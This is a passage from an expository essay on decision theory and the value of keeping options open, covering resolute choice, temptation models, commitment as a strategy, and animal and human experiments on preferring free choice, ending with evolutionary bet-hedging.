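The sophisticated chooser pays a fee to remove an option, while the resolute chooser gets the better result without paying. But it is disputed whether an agent can choose resolutely here, because on Tuesday it prefers the 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, choosing against one's own preferences to honour a plan seems to contradict the notion of preference. If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, the description of the outcomes should include that concern. The agent then prefers to wait on Tuesday, and a sophisticated chooser with the same concern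 would not pay the fee either. The same article holds that resoluteness makes no difference for Ulysses, because the song changes what he wants.

The philosopher Michael Bratman is more sympathetic to resoluteness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he thinks someone saving for retirement should keep to her plan even when she would rather spend the next contribution, because otherwise she would give in every time and later regret it. In later work he suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change the preference itself, which brings him closer to the critics.

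Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed the theory of resolute choice, had a narrower aim. In *Connections*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he presents the theory as the solution to "a very specific problem", that of agents whose way of evaluating risks does not fit expected-utility theory. Such an agent can abandon a plan even if its tastes stay the same. Suppose it holds one of a hundred numbered tickets, and tickets 35 to 100 win nothing. If it learns that its ticket is among the first 34, it can take either $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays $2,500 unless the ticket is number 1. Before it learns this, planning to gamble gives it a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and planning to take the sure money gives it a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. People tend to prefer the first plan. Once they can have the $2,400 for certain, many may want that instead.

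A sophisticated chooser that plans to gamble but foresees taking the sure money after the draw would pay beforehand to have the sure money withdrawn. A resolute chooser would stick to its plan and gamble. An expected-utility maximiser with stable tastes would need neither remedy, because the draw would not change its ranking of the gamble and the sure money.

Resoluteness has an awkward consequence in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and by then you will have no reason to drink. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and so cannot form the intention. It would pay someone to force it to drink, but the billionaire forbids this. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational agent would form the intention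 and then drink the toxin. Critics who find that absurd can reject resoluteness here and still accept it in the saver's case.

### Temptation

A smaller menu can also help an agent whose preferences don't change. In Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, the example is a woman who would like a vegetarian lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger if the restaurant serves one. She may resist the craving, but resisting is unpleasant. They value a menu M by

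U(M) = [the highest u(x) + v(x) among the items x in M] − [the highest v(y) among the items y in M].

Here u(x) is how good item x is for the agent when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. She chooses the item with the highest u + v. Self-control lowers her utility by the gap in v between the most tempting item and the one she chooses.

Suppose that a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2:

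| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| {salad} | Salad | (5 + 0) − 0 = 5 |
| {burger} | Burger | (2 + 2) − 2 = 2 |
| {salad, burger} | Salad, since 5 is more than 4 | (5 + 0) − 2 = 3 |

Adding the burger to the salad lowers the menu's value to her by 2 even though she refuses it, so she would pay up to 2 to eat where there are no burgers. If the burger's v were 4, she would order it, since 2 + 4 is more than 5. The larger menu would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, and she would pay up to 3 to avoid it. Raising v further would not lower the menu's value any more, because she is no longer resisting the burger.

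Strotz's theory predicts the same behaviour as Gul and Pesendorfer's when temptation is so strong that the agent always gives in, but the theories differ over whom commitment benefits. In Strotz's theory, commitment benefits the agent's Monday self but harms its Tuesday self, which would pay to have the early reward back. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime, so she is better off without the burger option. If she pays to avoid burgers but still orders salad whenever both are available, that is some evidence for their account, because under Strotz's theory she has no reason to remove an option she knows she will refuse.

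Their formula gives v the same influence on her choice whatever the menu contains. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, argue that the ability to resist may depend on what is available, and they let self-control weaken when temptation is present. A diner who normally chooses salad over a burger might then order the burger if the menu also lists a chocolate cake, even though she would never order the cake. Removing the cake would lead her to choose the salad again.

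### Giving up an option to influence others

Strotz's agent and the diner commit because of how they expect to choose or feel later. An agent with stable preferences and perfect self-control may still want fewer options if somebody else is watching. Suppose an army is defending a town with a bridge behind it, and an enemy is deciding whether to attack. The results for each side are:

| Outcome | Defender | Attacker |
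|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender retreats over the bridge | 4 | 5 |
| Attack, and the defender fights | 1 | −5 |

If the enemy attacks, the defender does better by retreating. The enemy can work this out, so it attacks, and the defender gets 4. If the defender burns the bridge first, it will have to fight. The enemy now expects −5 from attacking and stays away, and the defender gets 10. The defender would therefore accept a loss of up to 6 to destroy its own line of retreat.

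Burning the bridge works only if the enemy sees the fire before deciding whether to attack and believes that the defender can't rebuild the bridge in time. An enemy that doesn't notice will attack, and the defender will get 1 instead of 4. If the enemy attacks anyway with probability q, burning the bridge is worth 10 − 9q, which is more than 4 only when q is below two-thirds.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that being plainly and unalterably rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this with a robbery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies, so he swallows a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's best course is to leave before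 the police arrive. The man has a good reason to give up his ability to make rational choices for a while.

### The cost of considering a long menu

Choosing also takes time and effort. Suppose that each option on a menu is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and that finding out what one is worth costs 0.5. The best of n options is worth 10n/(n + 1) on average, so an agent that examines all of them expects

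10n/(n + 1) − 0.5n.

The agent's expected net payoff is 6 with three or four options and about 4.1 with ten, which is less than the 5 it could expect by picking one without looking.

However, the agent needn't examine every option. It could look at only three or, better still, stop at the first one worth at least 6.84. With an endless menu, it would then expect 6.84 after deducting the effort of searching, so a longer menu would do it no harm. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, called settling for a good enough option "satisficing". Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, finds satisficing hard to justify except as this kind of compromise between the benefits of searching further and the effort it takes. He also discusses Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's "rational shortlist", in which an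 agent narrows a long menu to a few options and then chooses the best.

An agent can save effort by making a shortlist and still go back to the other options if nothing on it is good enough. The effort of deliberating is therefore a weaker reason for commitment than the others. It justifies giving something up for a smaller menu only when ignoring options is impossible or difficult. For example, an official who must read every bid before awarding a contract may well want fewer firms to apply.

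### When an agent is both unsure and distrustful

A saver may need her money early for an emergency, but she may also waste it. Kreps's theory does not cover her, because it does not allow a preference for commitment. Neither does Gul and Pesendorfer's. They assume that combining two menus gives a menu no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. This condition, "set betweenness", allows for temptation but rules out a diner who strictly prefers a restaurant that serves both steak and salad to any restaurant that serves only one of them. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that an agent exposed to random temptations might reasonably violate the condition. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, consider it too restrictive even as an account of temptation.

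Strotz thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explains why people don't commit themselves more often. For the saver, the decision depends on how likely she is to use the money well or badly, and how much is at stake each way. Let p be the probability that she will withdraw it for a good reason and G the resulting gain. Let q be the probability that she will waste it and L the resulting loss. If resisting temptation costs her nothing, she should keep access to the money when

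p × G > q × L.

Suppose p is 0.1, G is 30, q is 0.5 and L is 8. Access then brings an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 4, so she should lock the money away and would pay up to 1 to do it. If p were 0.2, the expected gain would be 6 and she should keep access. Any effort needed to resist temptation is a further reason to lock the money away.

She may do better with a partial commitment, such as an account with a penalty for early withdrawal. Suppose she will pay at most 5 to withdraw the money when she is tempted. A penalty of 6 stops her. In an emergency she pays the 6 and still gains 24, so the account is worth 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 to her, compared with 0 for a locked account and −1 for one with free access. This works only if she wants the money more in an emergency than when she is tempted. If her cravings are stronger than her needs, a penalty large enough to stop her when she is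 tempted will also stop her in an emergency, and she will need someone else, such as a trustee, to judge her reasons for withdrawing.

These calculations use her present preferences as the standard, but those may be the preferences to distrust. Strotz pointed out that people also commit themselves for immediate pleasure, for example by going into debt. He suggested letting people make only commitments that take effect at least a couple of years later, because he trusted their judgement about dividing resources between distant dates more than their judgement about the near future.

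Timing can also reduce the conflict. If the saver will learn what she needs before temptation arises, she can keep her options open until she learns it and then commit herself. In Hammond's version of the Ulysses story, the crew can still tie Ulysses up after steering towards the island, provided they have a rope on board and do it before they can hear the song. Until then, he can change course if he learns something new.

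## Experiments on whether people and animals value choice itself

Agents can have good reasons to want more options or fewer. Psychologists have looked for people and animals that want more options even without such reasons. Most of their experiments have two stages. In the first, the subject picks a "free" path or a "forced" path. In the second, the free path offers a choice between two or more actions, while the forced path requires a single action. If the subject keeps picking the free path when both bring the same rewards, it seems to value choosing.

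The cost test shows an intrinsic preference only if the subject also knowingly gives up something for a useless option. Researchers can tell a person what reward each option gives, but an animal has to learn this by trial and error and may never be certain that an option is useless.

### Rats, pigeons and hens

In 1970, Voss and Homzie let rats pick between a direct path through a maze and a path with a choice of routes. Perdue, Evans and colleagues (2014) report in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* that the rats picked the path with the choice, although both paths led to the same outcome. But the rats may have been exploring. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) note in *To know or not to know?*, a review of research on animal curiosity, that rats investigate mazes even without a reward and spend more time in unfamiliar parts.

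In *Freedom and knowledge* (1975), Charles Catania tested pigeons in a box with only a few keys to peck, which limited how much they could explore. Pecking one white key eventually lit up two more keys, while pecking another white key lit up only one. Food came after the same interval in either case. The pigeons preferred the white key that led to two, and Goldsmith's *Choosing to Choose* (2013) found the same preference in hens. However, the birds may have preferred two lit keys because they had more to look at. Catania tried lighting two keys of which only one ever produced food, but the birds could tell from the colours which key that was, and pigeons also prefer informative colours.

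Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, dealt with both problems by lighting four keys every time. Only green keys produced food, after a fixed interval. The free path led to three green keys and one red, and the forced path to one green and three red. Both paths therefore had the same number of lights, variety of colours and amount of information. The pigeons still consistently preferred the free path.

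The pigeons didn't have to give up any food to take the free path, though, and Catania and Sagvolden suggest a reason for the preference that has nothing to do with valuing choice. A bird may learn that the key it favours at the moment is more often available on the free path. Suppose it prefers to peck the key nearest its beak, and the odd colour is equally likely to be on any of the four keys. Pecking the nearest key then produces food with probability 3/4 on the free path and 1/4 on the forced path. A pigeon that dislikes stretching would therefore prefer the free path, but its preference would be derived from that dislike. Catania and Sagvolden also mention that natural selection may have favoured animals that prefer free choice.

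Other experiments with pigeons suggest that the preference for choice depends on what the extra option is worth. Perdue and her co-authors describe one by Hayes and colleagues (1981), in which pigeons could go straight to a large, delayed reward or choose between that reward and a smaller, earlier one. They preferred to have the choice when the smaller reward was reasonably good, but otherwise went straight to the large one. An animal that valued choosing for its own sake should have wanted the choice in both cases. The preference also seems to depend on the procedure, since Pisacreta and Kocks (1984) reported the opposite preference in *Preference for a Forced-Choice Fixed-Ratio Schedule over an Equivalent Free-Choice Response Chain*.

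### Monkeys that choose the order of their tasks

Perdue and colleagues wanted to give animals a choice that didn't affect their rewards or workload. They tested six capuchins and five rhesus macaques on four easy computer games, such as chasing a moving target with a cursor. A monkey had to finish all four games before it could start the set again, and it earned up to four pellets per game. At the start of each set, it picked one of two icons, which determined whether the monkey or the computer would choose the order of the games.

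In the first experiment, the computer repeated the order the monkey had most recently chosen. None of the monkeys showed a significant preference for choosing. The capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5 per cent of the time and the macaques 51.9 per cent. Five of the monkeys then completed about 500 sets with the same pair of icons, in case they needed longer to learn what the icons did, and still showed no preference. Perdue and her co-authors thought the monkeys might have been treating both icons as start buttons.

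When the computer used a random order instead, all the monkeys came to prefer choosing after enough experience. In a further comparison with the repeated order, some still preferred to choose, but less strongly. In their review *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, Englund and Cronin (2023) omit these qualifications and write only that the monkeys maintained their preference.

The result with random orders doesn't show that monkeys value choice itself, because a monkey that cares which game comes first has an ordinary reason to set the order. Repeating the monkey's own earlier order is a better control, but the monkey may no longer want that order, in which case choosing again has option value in the usual sense. The monkeys that still preferred to choose also had plenty of experience in which choosing was better than a random order, and they may have kept choosing out of habit.

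In another experiment that Englund and Cronin describe, Perdue and Brown let capuchins choose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same average reward. Whenever a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it disappeared if the monkey neglected it for long enough. Picking a shrinking icon restored it to full size. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it on the screen.

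The capuchins seem to have given something up to keep an option, but not much. Both icons gave the same amount of food on average, so a capuchin that went back to the less-liked icon lost only one turn at its preferred level of risk. It also had no guarantee that its favourite icon would keep giving food, so it may have kept the other one as insurance.

### Animals that pay for information they can't use

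Animals sometimes give up food for information that can't help them get more of it. In one common experiment, an animal picks one of two options and then waits, perhaps for ten seconds, to find out whether it will get food. Only one option gives a signal at the start of the wait that shows whether food is coming. Many species prefer that option, even though they can't do anything with the information.

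In *Paradoxical choice in rats*, Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik found that rats would sacrifice up to 20 per cent of their potential rewards for the signal, but switched to the other option when the loss rose to 60 per cent. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it is five times less profitable, but goldfish showed no preference for it.

Researchers disagree about why animals do this. The animals may find uncertainty unpleasant and want to end it early. Or the signal for food may become attractive because food so often follows it, while the signal for no food deters them only slightly. The second explanation fits pigeons better, since they seem uninterested in signals that only indicate that no food is coming. The first fits rats better, because they prefer the informative option even when food has no distinct signal.

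An animal that gave up food for a free-choice path might therefore be doing so for something other than the choice, such as an early sign of what it will get. Catania and Sagvolden were right to equalise the information on their two paths, but their pigeons didn't have to give up anything for the free-choice path. The experiments in which animals do give up food are about information. Neither kind of experiment shows an animal giving up food for an option it knows is useless.

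### The disappearing doors

Experimenters can give people the relevant facts and charge them real money, which is harder to do with animals. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Each player had 100 clicks. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, and a click on another door moved the player there but paid nothing, so every move cost the player one payment. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, but the players didn't know this.

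For some of the 157 players, the doors always stayed open. For the others, a door shrank with every click the player made elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 such clicks, unless the player clicked on it, which restored it to full size. Players switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors always stayed open and 16.70 times when they could vanish. Players whose doors stayed open earned 8 per cent less than they could have by staying in one room throughout, and those whose doors could vanish earned 14 per cent less.

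Shin and Ariely accept that this experiment doesn't show that the players made a mistake, because they could learn what the rooms paid only by visiting them. Suppose a player needs 15 clicks in each room to judge it. With safe doors, she can visit the rooms in turn and switch only twice, but with vanishing doors she has to keep returning to the other rooms, which takes at least six switches. The extra switching could then be worthwhile for the information it provides.

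To test this explanation, Shin and Ariely gave some players in a second experiment more information. The 105 players each had 50 clicks, and every room paid an average of 6 cents. A third of the conditions gave no information, as before. In another third, players had a full practice game first. In the rest, they were told that all three rooms had the same average and were shown graphs of how the payments varied, but not which graph belonged to which room. Informed players switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more, and the extra information did not significantly reduce this effect.

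The cost test allows for ignorance as an excuse, but ignorance can hardly explain why players who knew that the averages were equal switched rooms. Switching could not raise their expected earnings, and it cost them about 6 cents each time. They may still have had a reason to switch, because the rooms differed in how much the payments varied, and a player who enjoys an occasional large win might look for the room that offers one. According to a popular account on Dan Ariely's website, players kept switching even when they also had to pay a cash fee.

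Shin and Ariely doubted that these players wanted flexibility. In their last experiment they varied whether players could reactivate a door, and took the results as initial evidence that people were avoiding a loss. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, and they may become attached to options in the same way. Someone who dislikes losing options will pay to keep the third door but not to add a fourth, whereas someone who likes having options should pay as readily for either. A dislike of losing options could still count as intrinsic, but it is narrower than a preference for larger menus.

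### When keeping doors open makes sense

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that players of the door game behave sensibly given the environments they might be in. Alternatives are worth preserving where options wear out with use. An animal feeding on a berry bush, for example, gradually uses it up, so it needs to know where other bushes are. But alternatives are worth abandoning where options improve with use. Somebody learning the violin gets more out of it the longer she practises, and keeping up the piano and cello as well will only hold her back.

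They tested this by turning the rooms into casinos with slot machines and having 63 students play in three casinos each. According to rumour, the machines in one casino paid less the longer a player stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third stayed the same. In fact none of the machines changed. The three rooms in a casino paid averages of 50, 55 and 60 points, so students could gain by comparing them, but they lost about 55 points each time they moved.

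In the casino where the machines supposedly stayed the same, students moved 5.5 times on average when the rooms were always open and 8.9 times when neglected rooms would close. This replicates Shin and Ariely's result. The threat of closure had a much larger effect in the casino where the machines supposedly wore out. As students gained experience, they moved less and got better at picking out the rooms that paid well. Neth and his co-authors cite an earlier study by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), which found that people are more willing to let poor options go when they can easily tell them from good ones.

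These results suggest that much of the clicking in the door game depends on what people expect the doors to lead to. If players valued open doors only for their own sake, a rumour about slot machines should have made no difference. But the threat of closure also increased switching in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, and where losing the other rooms should have mattered least. Neth and colleagues suggest that students may not have fully trusted the rumour, or that a general habit of keeping something in reserve makes sense because real options rarely come with a guarantee. The second suggestion would explain the habit, but because none of the students had such a guarantee, it remains unsettled whether a player who had one and believed it would still pay to keep a door open.

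### Keeping options open as entropy

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and Mathys (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, use "keeping options open" in a different sense. They start from active inference, a theory on which agents act so as to avoid being surprised by what they observe. They derive from it that people should want valuable outcomes and should also want a wide spread of possible outcomes. The measure of spread is entropy:

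H = −Σ p(o) × log₂ p(o), summed over the possible outcomes o,

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit and four have 2 bits. Schwartenbeck and his co-authors gave people a series of choices between two alternatives and found that a model with this extra term explained the choices better than one in which people only maximise utility. They found the same attraction to entropy in a control task where the outcomes had no explicit value.

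However, an agent can have high entropy over outcomes without having any options. Someone who must accept the result of a coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and nothing to choose. Conversely, when both of his actions are available, Greedy John has two options but zero entropy, because he is certain to take the two million dollars. People might like a spread of outcomes because they are curious or enjoy variety, which is different from liking to have more options. The experiment is therefore evidence that people want something besides expected reward, but only weak evidence about whether they want choices.

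### Too many options

Long menus can discourage people from buying, which one might not expect if people valued choice for its own sake. The best-known evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a food shop and offered either 24 jams or 6. When there were 24 jams, 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped, compared with 40 per cent when there were 6. But about 30 per cent of those who stopped at the smaller display bought a jar, compared with 3 per cent at the larger one. Psychologists call this effect choice overload.

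Later work suggests that choice overload is much less general than it first appeared. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain these differences in *Choice Overload* (2015). They concluded that having many options causes overload when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people don't know what they want, or they intend to choose something rather than browse. There is little evidence from animals, but Englund and Beran reported in 2022 that they found no evidence of choice overload in rhesus macaques or capuchins.

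Choice overload is weaker evidence against an intrinsic preference for options than it may seem. Iyengar and Lepper measured what people did when presented with a set of options, but didn't ask the shoppers which set they preferred. The closest evidence of their preference is that a larger share stopped at the display of 24 jams, though a big display is also easier to notice. Someone can like having a choice and still find it tiring to compare 24 jams. The experiments with free and forced paths usually compare having one option with having two, so choosing takes hardly any effort.

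### Giving up rewards in order to choose

*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports the most careful attempt to rule out the other explanations. Participants first picked a free or a forced path. On the free path they chose between two abstract images, and on the forced path the computer told them which image to select. Each image had a fixed chance of producing a reward, which appeared as a large green euro sign. Before the test, participants practised on both paths until they had learned which images produced rewards.

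In the first experiment, with 58 participants, the better free image gave a reward exactly as often as the forced one, which was half the time in some rounds and more often or always in others. Participants picked the free path in 64 per cent of the test trials. The most informative rounds are those in which the better image always gave a reward. The second free image never did in these rounds, so the free path added only a chance to make a mistake. Participants got a reward 98.9 per cent of the time on the free path and every time on the forced one, but they still picked the free path 66 per cent of the time.

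Curiosity and exploration do not easily explain this preference. The participants had nothing left to learn, they almost always selected the image that paid, and their preference for the free path didn't fade as the trials went on. The same rounds are also evidence against two ways people might overvalue the free path by accident.

The first is a bias in learning. Suppose that both free images pay half the time and that a learner has tried each of them twice. It will have seen each image pay on none, half or all of its tries, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If it values the free path by whichever image has done better so far, its estimate will average

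7/16 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.69,

although the true figure is 0.5. A forced path with one such image gets an unbiased estimate of 0.5. Many learning algorithms have this bias. But it disappears when one image always pays and the other never does, because the learner then sees the true figures from the start.

The second is that after people choose between two things that seem about equally good, they tend to like the one they chose more than they did before. They have no need to do this after choosing an image that always brings a reward over one that never does.

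The second experiment put a price on choosing. For 36 new participants, the better free image paid 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent, while the forced image became steadily more generous:

| Chance of a reward on the forced path | Best chance on the free path | Share of trials in which participants picked the free path |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 68% |
| 85% | 75% | 49% |
| 95% | 75% | 39% |

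Munuera and colleagues estimate that the average participant was indifferent between the free and forced paths when the forced path gave a reward 88 per cent of the time, 17 per cent more often than the better free image. At that point, always picking the free path would lose about 13 rewards in every hundred trials. The participants knew the approximate odds. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the better free image gave a reward between 70 and 73 per cent of the time, and they judged the forced images about as accurately as the free ones.

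The 39 per cent in the last row should carry less weight. People in experiments often try the worse option now and then, out of boredom or carelessness, which would lead to some choices of the free path however small its reward. But this wouldn't explain a preference for the free path when both paths offer the same reward, and the indifference point depends on that preference.

This is the strongest result on the cost test, but the cost was not quite real. Participants got 40 euros for taking part and believed that 10 euros of it depended on doing every trial correctly, but the green euro signs on the screen did not convert into money. Munuera and his co-authors expect that large enough payments for each success would eventually end the preference in most people.

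In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice* (2017), Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot let participants make a decision themselves or delegate it, with real money at stake. Participants kept the decision more often than would have maximized their earnings, both when they stood to gain and when they stood to lose. Overconfidence didn't explain this, because the researchers accounted for how well participants said they expected to do. They also seemed aware that they were giving up money. This meets both requirements of the cost test, but participants paid to make the decision themselves, and might have felt differently about paying for a longer list of options.

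### What people are paying for

Munuera's third experiment suggests that people prefer the free path because it gives them control. The 36 participants from the second experiment took part, and every image now paid 75 per cent of the time. On the forced path, the computer picked one of two images at random, so that path offered as much variety as the free one. Participants still picked the free path 69 per cent of the time. Since the spread of outcomes was the same on both paths, Schwartenbeck's entropy can't account for this preference.

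The computer then swapped the image that a participant had selected for the other one in 15 or 30 per cent of trials. This reduced the share of free choices by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points respectively, which could have been due to chance. But participants who had just been on the forced path became less likely to go back to the free one. Participants on the free path normally stayed with an image that had just been rewarded and were more likely to leave one that hadn't, but after a swap they tended to repeat their choice whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and his co-authors interpret this as an attempt to keep a sense of control.

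The preference also varied widely between people. In the first experiment, 41 of the 58 participants preferred the free path overall. About 28 per cent of all participants behaved as if they gave weight to the worst image on the free path, even though they rarely or never selected it, and they avoided choosing when that image was bad. These participants wanted fewer options, apparently because they feared choosing badly, whereas Gorno and Natenzon's pessimist wants more options because it fears what its tastes will turn out to be.

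To fit most participants' behaviour, Munuera and his co-authors had to add a fixed bonus to the value of any reward the person got by choosing freely. The best model included this bonus for 33 of the 41 people who preferred the free path, and it fitted better than a model in which people simply had a habit of clicking on that path. Learning and exploration therefore leave most of the preference for free choice unexplained, and the unexplained part is a tendency to overvalue rewards obtained by choosing freely.

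Whether the preference is intrinsic depends on how we describe the results. If the result is a green euro sign, participants gave up results in order to choose, so their preference for the free path was not merely derived from the results. If the result is "a euro sign that I won by my own choice", the free path was a means to a result they valued more. The same problem came up with resolute choosers, because we can always include their concern for keeping to a plan in the description of the outcome. The second description still puts a value on choosing, so the intrinsic preference it implies is for the act of choosing from the menu rather than for the menu itself.

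Valuing choice itself is different from wanting a larger menu. A person who values choosing may be content with two options and see no point in a third that she knows she won't use. The experiments with free and forced paths don't test whether people want a third option, because they compare having a choice with having none. The door game comes closer, since players start with three options and can lose some. But those players were unsure what the rooms would pay, or disliked losing a door they already had. An experiment would separate the two preferences if it offered people a third image, told them truthfully that it never paid, and charged them money for it.

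## Whether natural selection explains the preference

People who give up rewards in order to choose may have inherited the tendency from ancestors who left more descendants because of it. But natural selection could have favoured any of three traits: flexibility, a derived preference for options, or an intrinsic one. A bird that eats seeds in winter and insects in summer is flexible, but it may switch by reflex without preferring anything. If it also nests near both a wood and a marsh in case one runs out of food, it has a derived preference for options. If it would fly further every day to stay near the marsh even though it knew the marsh would never have food again, its preference would be intrinsic. The argument that flexible animals survive better explains the change of diet, but not yet why a bird would want two feeding grounds, and still less why it would want a useless one.

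### When flexibility pays

A model with invented numbers can illustrate when selection favours flexibility. Each generation has weather of kind A or kind B, which affects every animal alike. A specialist type doubles in number in A and halves in B. A flexible type multiplies by 1.4 in both. Because numbers multiply from one generation to the next, specialists that meet one A and one B are back where they started, although the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Their long-run growth per generation is the geometric mean of their multipliers. If A makes up a proportion p of generations, this is

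2ᵖ × 0.5¹⁻ᵖ = 2²ᵖ⁻¹.

| Share of generations that are A | Specialist's average multiplier | Specialist's long-run growth | Flexible type's long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 1.55 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 95% | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.40 |

The specialist needs A in about 74 per cent of generations to match the flexible type in the long run. Its ordinary average is higher than the flexible type's once A exceeds 60 per cent, so between 60 and 74 per cent the specialist has the higher average but the flexible type grows more in the long run. In ten generations with seven As and three Bs, for example, the specialists multiply by 16 and the flexible animals by about 29.

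Biologists call this long-run measure geometric-mean fitness. A trait is a form of bet-hedging if it lowers a type's average success per generation but raises the geometric mean by making success steadier. The flexible type is bet-hedging at 70 per cent A but not at 50 per cent, where it does better on both measures.

The geometric mean matters here because all the specialists meet the same weather. If each had an independent chance of meeting A, good and bad luck would cancel out within a large population, which would then grow by the ordinary average. The specialists would win whenever that chance was above 60 per cent. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, predict from this difference that people should dislike shared risks more than risks that each person runs separately. They report that experiments by Oprea and Robalino found this stronger dislike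 of shared risks even when people shared the risk only with the others in the laboratory.

The model does not require the flexible type to choose anything. It might have a coat that is tolerable in all weathers. It might instead detect the weather and behave accordingly, in which case it would double every time, except that supporting its senses and brain reduces its multiplier from 2 to 1.4. Only the second animal has something like a set of options to choose from. A lineage can hedge its bets even if none of its members is flexible. If half of each generation's offspring specialise in A and half in B, the lineage multiplies by 1.25 whatever the weather. If A and B are equally likely, a lineage with only one kind of specialist would not grow.

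### Herders who keep goats and camels

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, apply the same arithmetic to herders in the dry north of Kenya. Goat herds there grow about three times as fast as camel herds on average, even allowing for the many goats that die in droughts. A herder who wanted the fastest average growth would keep only goats, but herders there prefer to keep both. Price and Jones put a household's chance of lasting long term at nearly 70 per cent with a mixed herd of mostly camels, and at 0.4 per cent with only goats.

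The figure for goats matches the computer model in *A model of herd composition that maximises household viability* (Mace, 1988), which simulated households over 50 years. Each household began with livestock worth 80 female goats, roughly enough to feed a family without selling breeding animals. Only 4 in 1,000 of the households that kept only goats still had a herd at the end. A drought does lasting damage because, in the next good year, the herd can grow only from the animals that survived.

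Real pastoralists still keep several species, according to Tufts Now's *How to Think Like a Pastoralist* (2026). It adds that the species eat different foods, and that sheep and goats reproduce faster than camels, so a herder can replace them sooner after a loss.

Keeping a mixed herd differs from keeping options open. A herder who can trade goats for camels whenever he likes has the same choices whether or not his herd is mixed. The mixed herd protects him because goats and camels do not suffer equally in a drought, and it would do so even if he never learned anything or made another decision. An option is useful only to an agent that may learn something before it chooses. Selection for bet-hedging is therefore not automatically selection for a preference for larger menus.

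A sensible attitude to risks that multiply wealth also doesn't have to be inborn. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* reports an experiment in which people were given gambles that either added to their wealth or multiplied it. People were close to neutral about risk when gains and losses were added and much more cautious when they were multiplied, which is roughly how to make wealth grow fastest in each case. The same people can evidently adjust to either kind of gamble.

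Price and Jones do propose that pessimism is an inherited trait. An organism that judged every gamble by the average number of offspring it would produce would take too many risks, because a single season without survivors cancels all earlier gains. Selection could correct this by making the organism give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities warrant.

Such pessimism would make options more attractive. In the earlier example, where a has a 0.6 probability of being the option worth 10, an agent that uses the true probabilities will give up as much as 4 to keep b as well. A pessimist that squares the probability of a good result values a alone at 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 and both together at 10, so it will give up as much as 6.4. But neither agent will give up anything for b once it is certain that a will be the better option. Selection for this kind of pessimism would strengthen a derived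 preference for options without producing an intrinsic one.

### Why an organism would not just calculate

An organism that understood its world perfectly would need only one desire, to leave as many descendants as possible. It could work out everything else, including which options to keep open. Real animals desire food, warmth and sex, so selection must favour wanting some of the means as well as the end. For the same reasons, it might also favour a desire to keep options open.

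Spurrett starts with a more basic question, why animals have preferences at all. An animal has to use the same legs for finding water, chasing food and running away, and the advantages and disadvantages of each keep changing. If it represents how much each action is worth on a common scale, it can accept a little extra danger to get a lot of water. Some behaviour doesn't need such representations. A sea slug will eat almost anything, including its own eggs, but it releases a hormone that suppresses eating while it lays them, so it doesn't have to represent them as a poor meal. Spurrett therefore claims only that selection will favour preferences when their benefits outweigh the disadvantages of producing them and the necessary changes in design are available.

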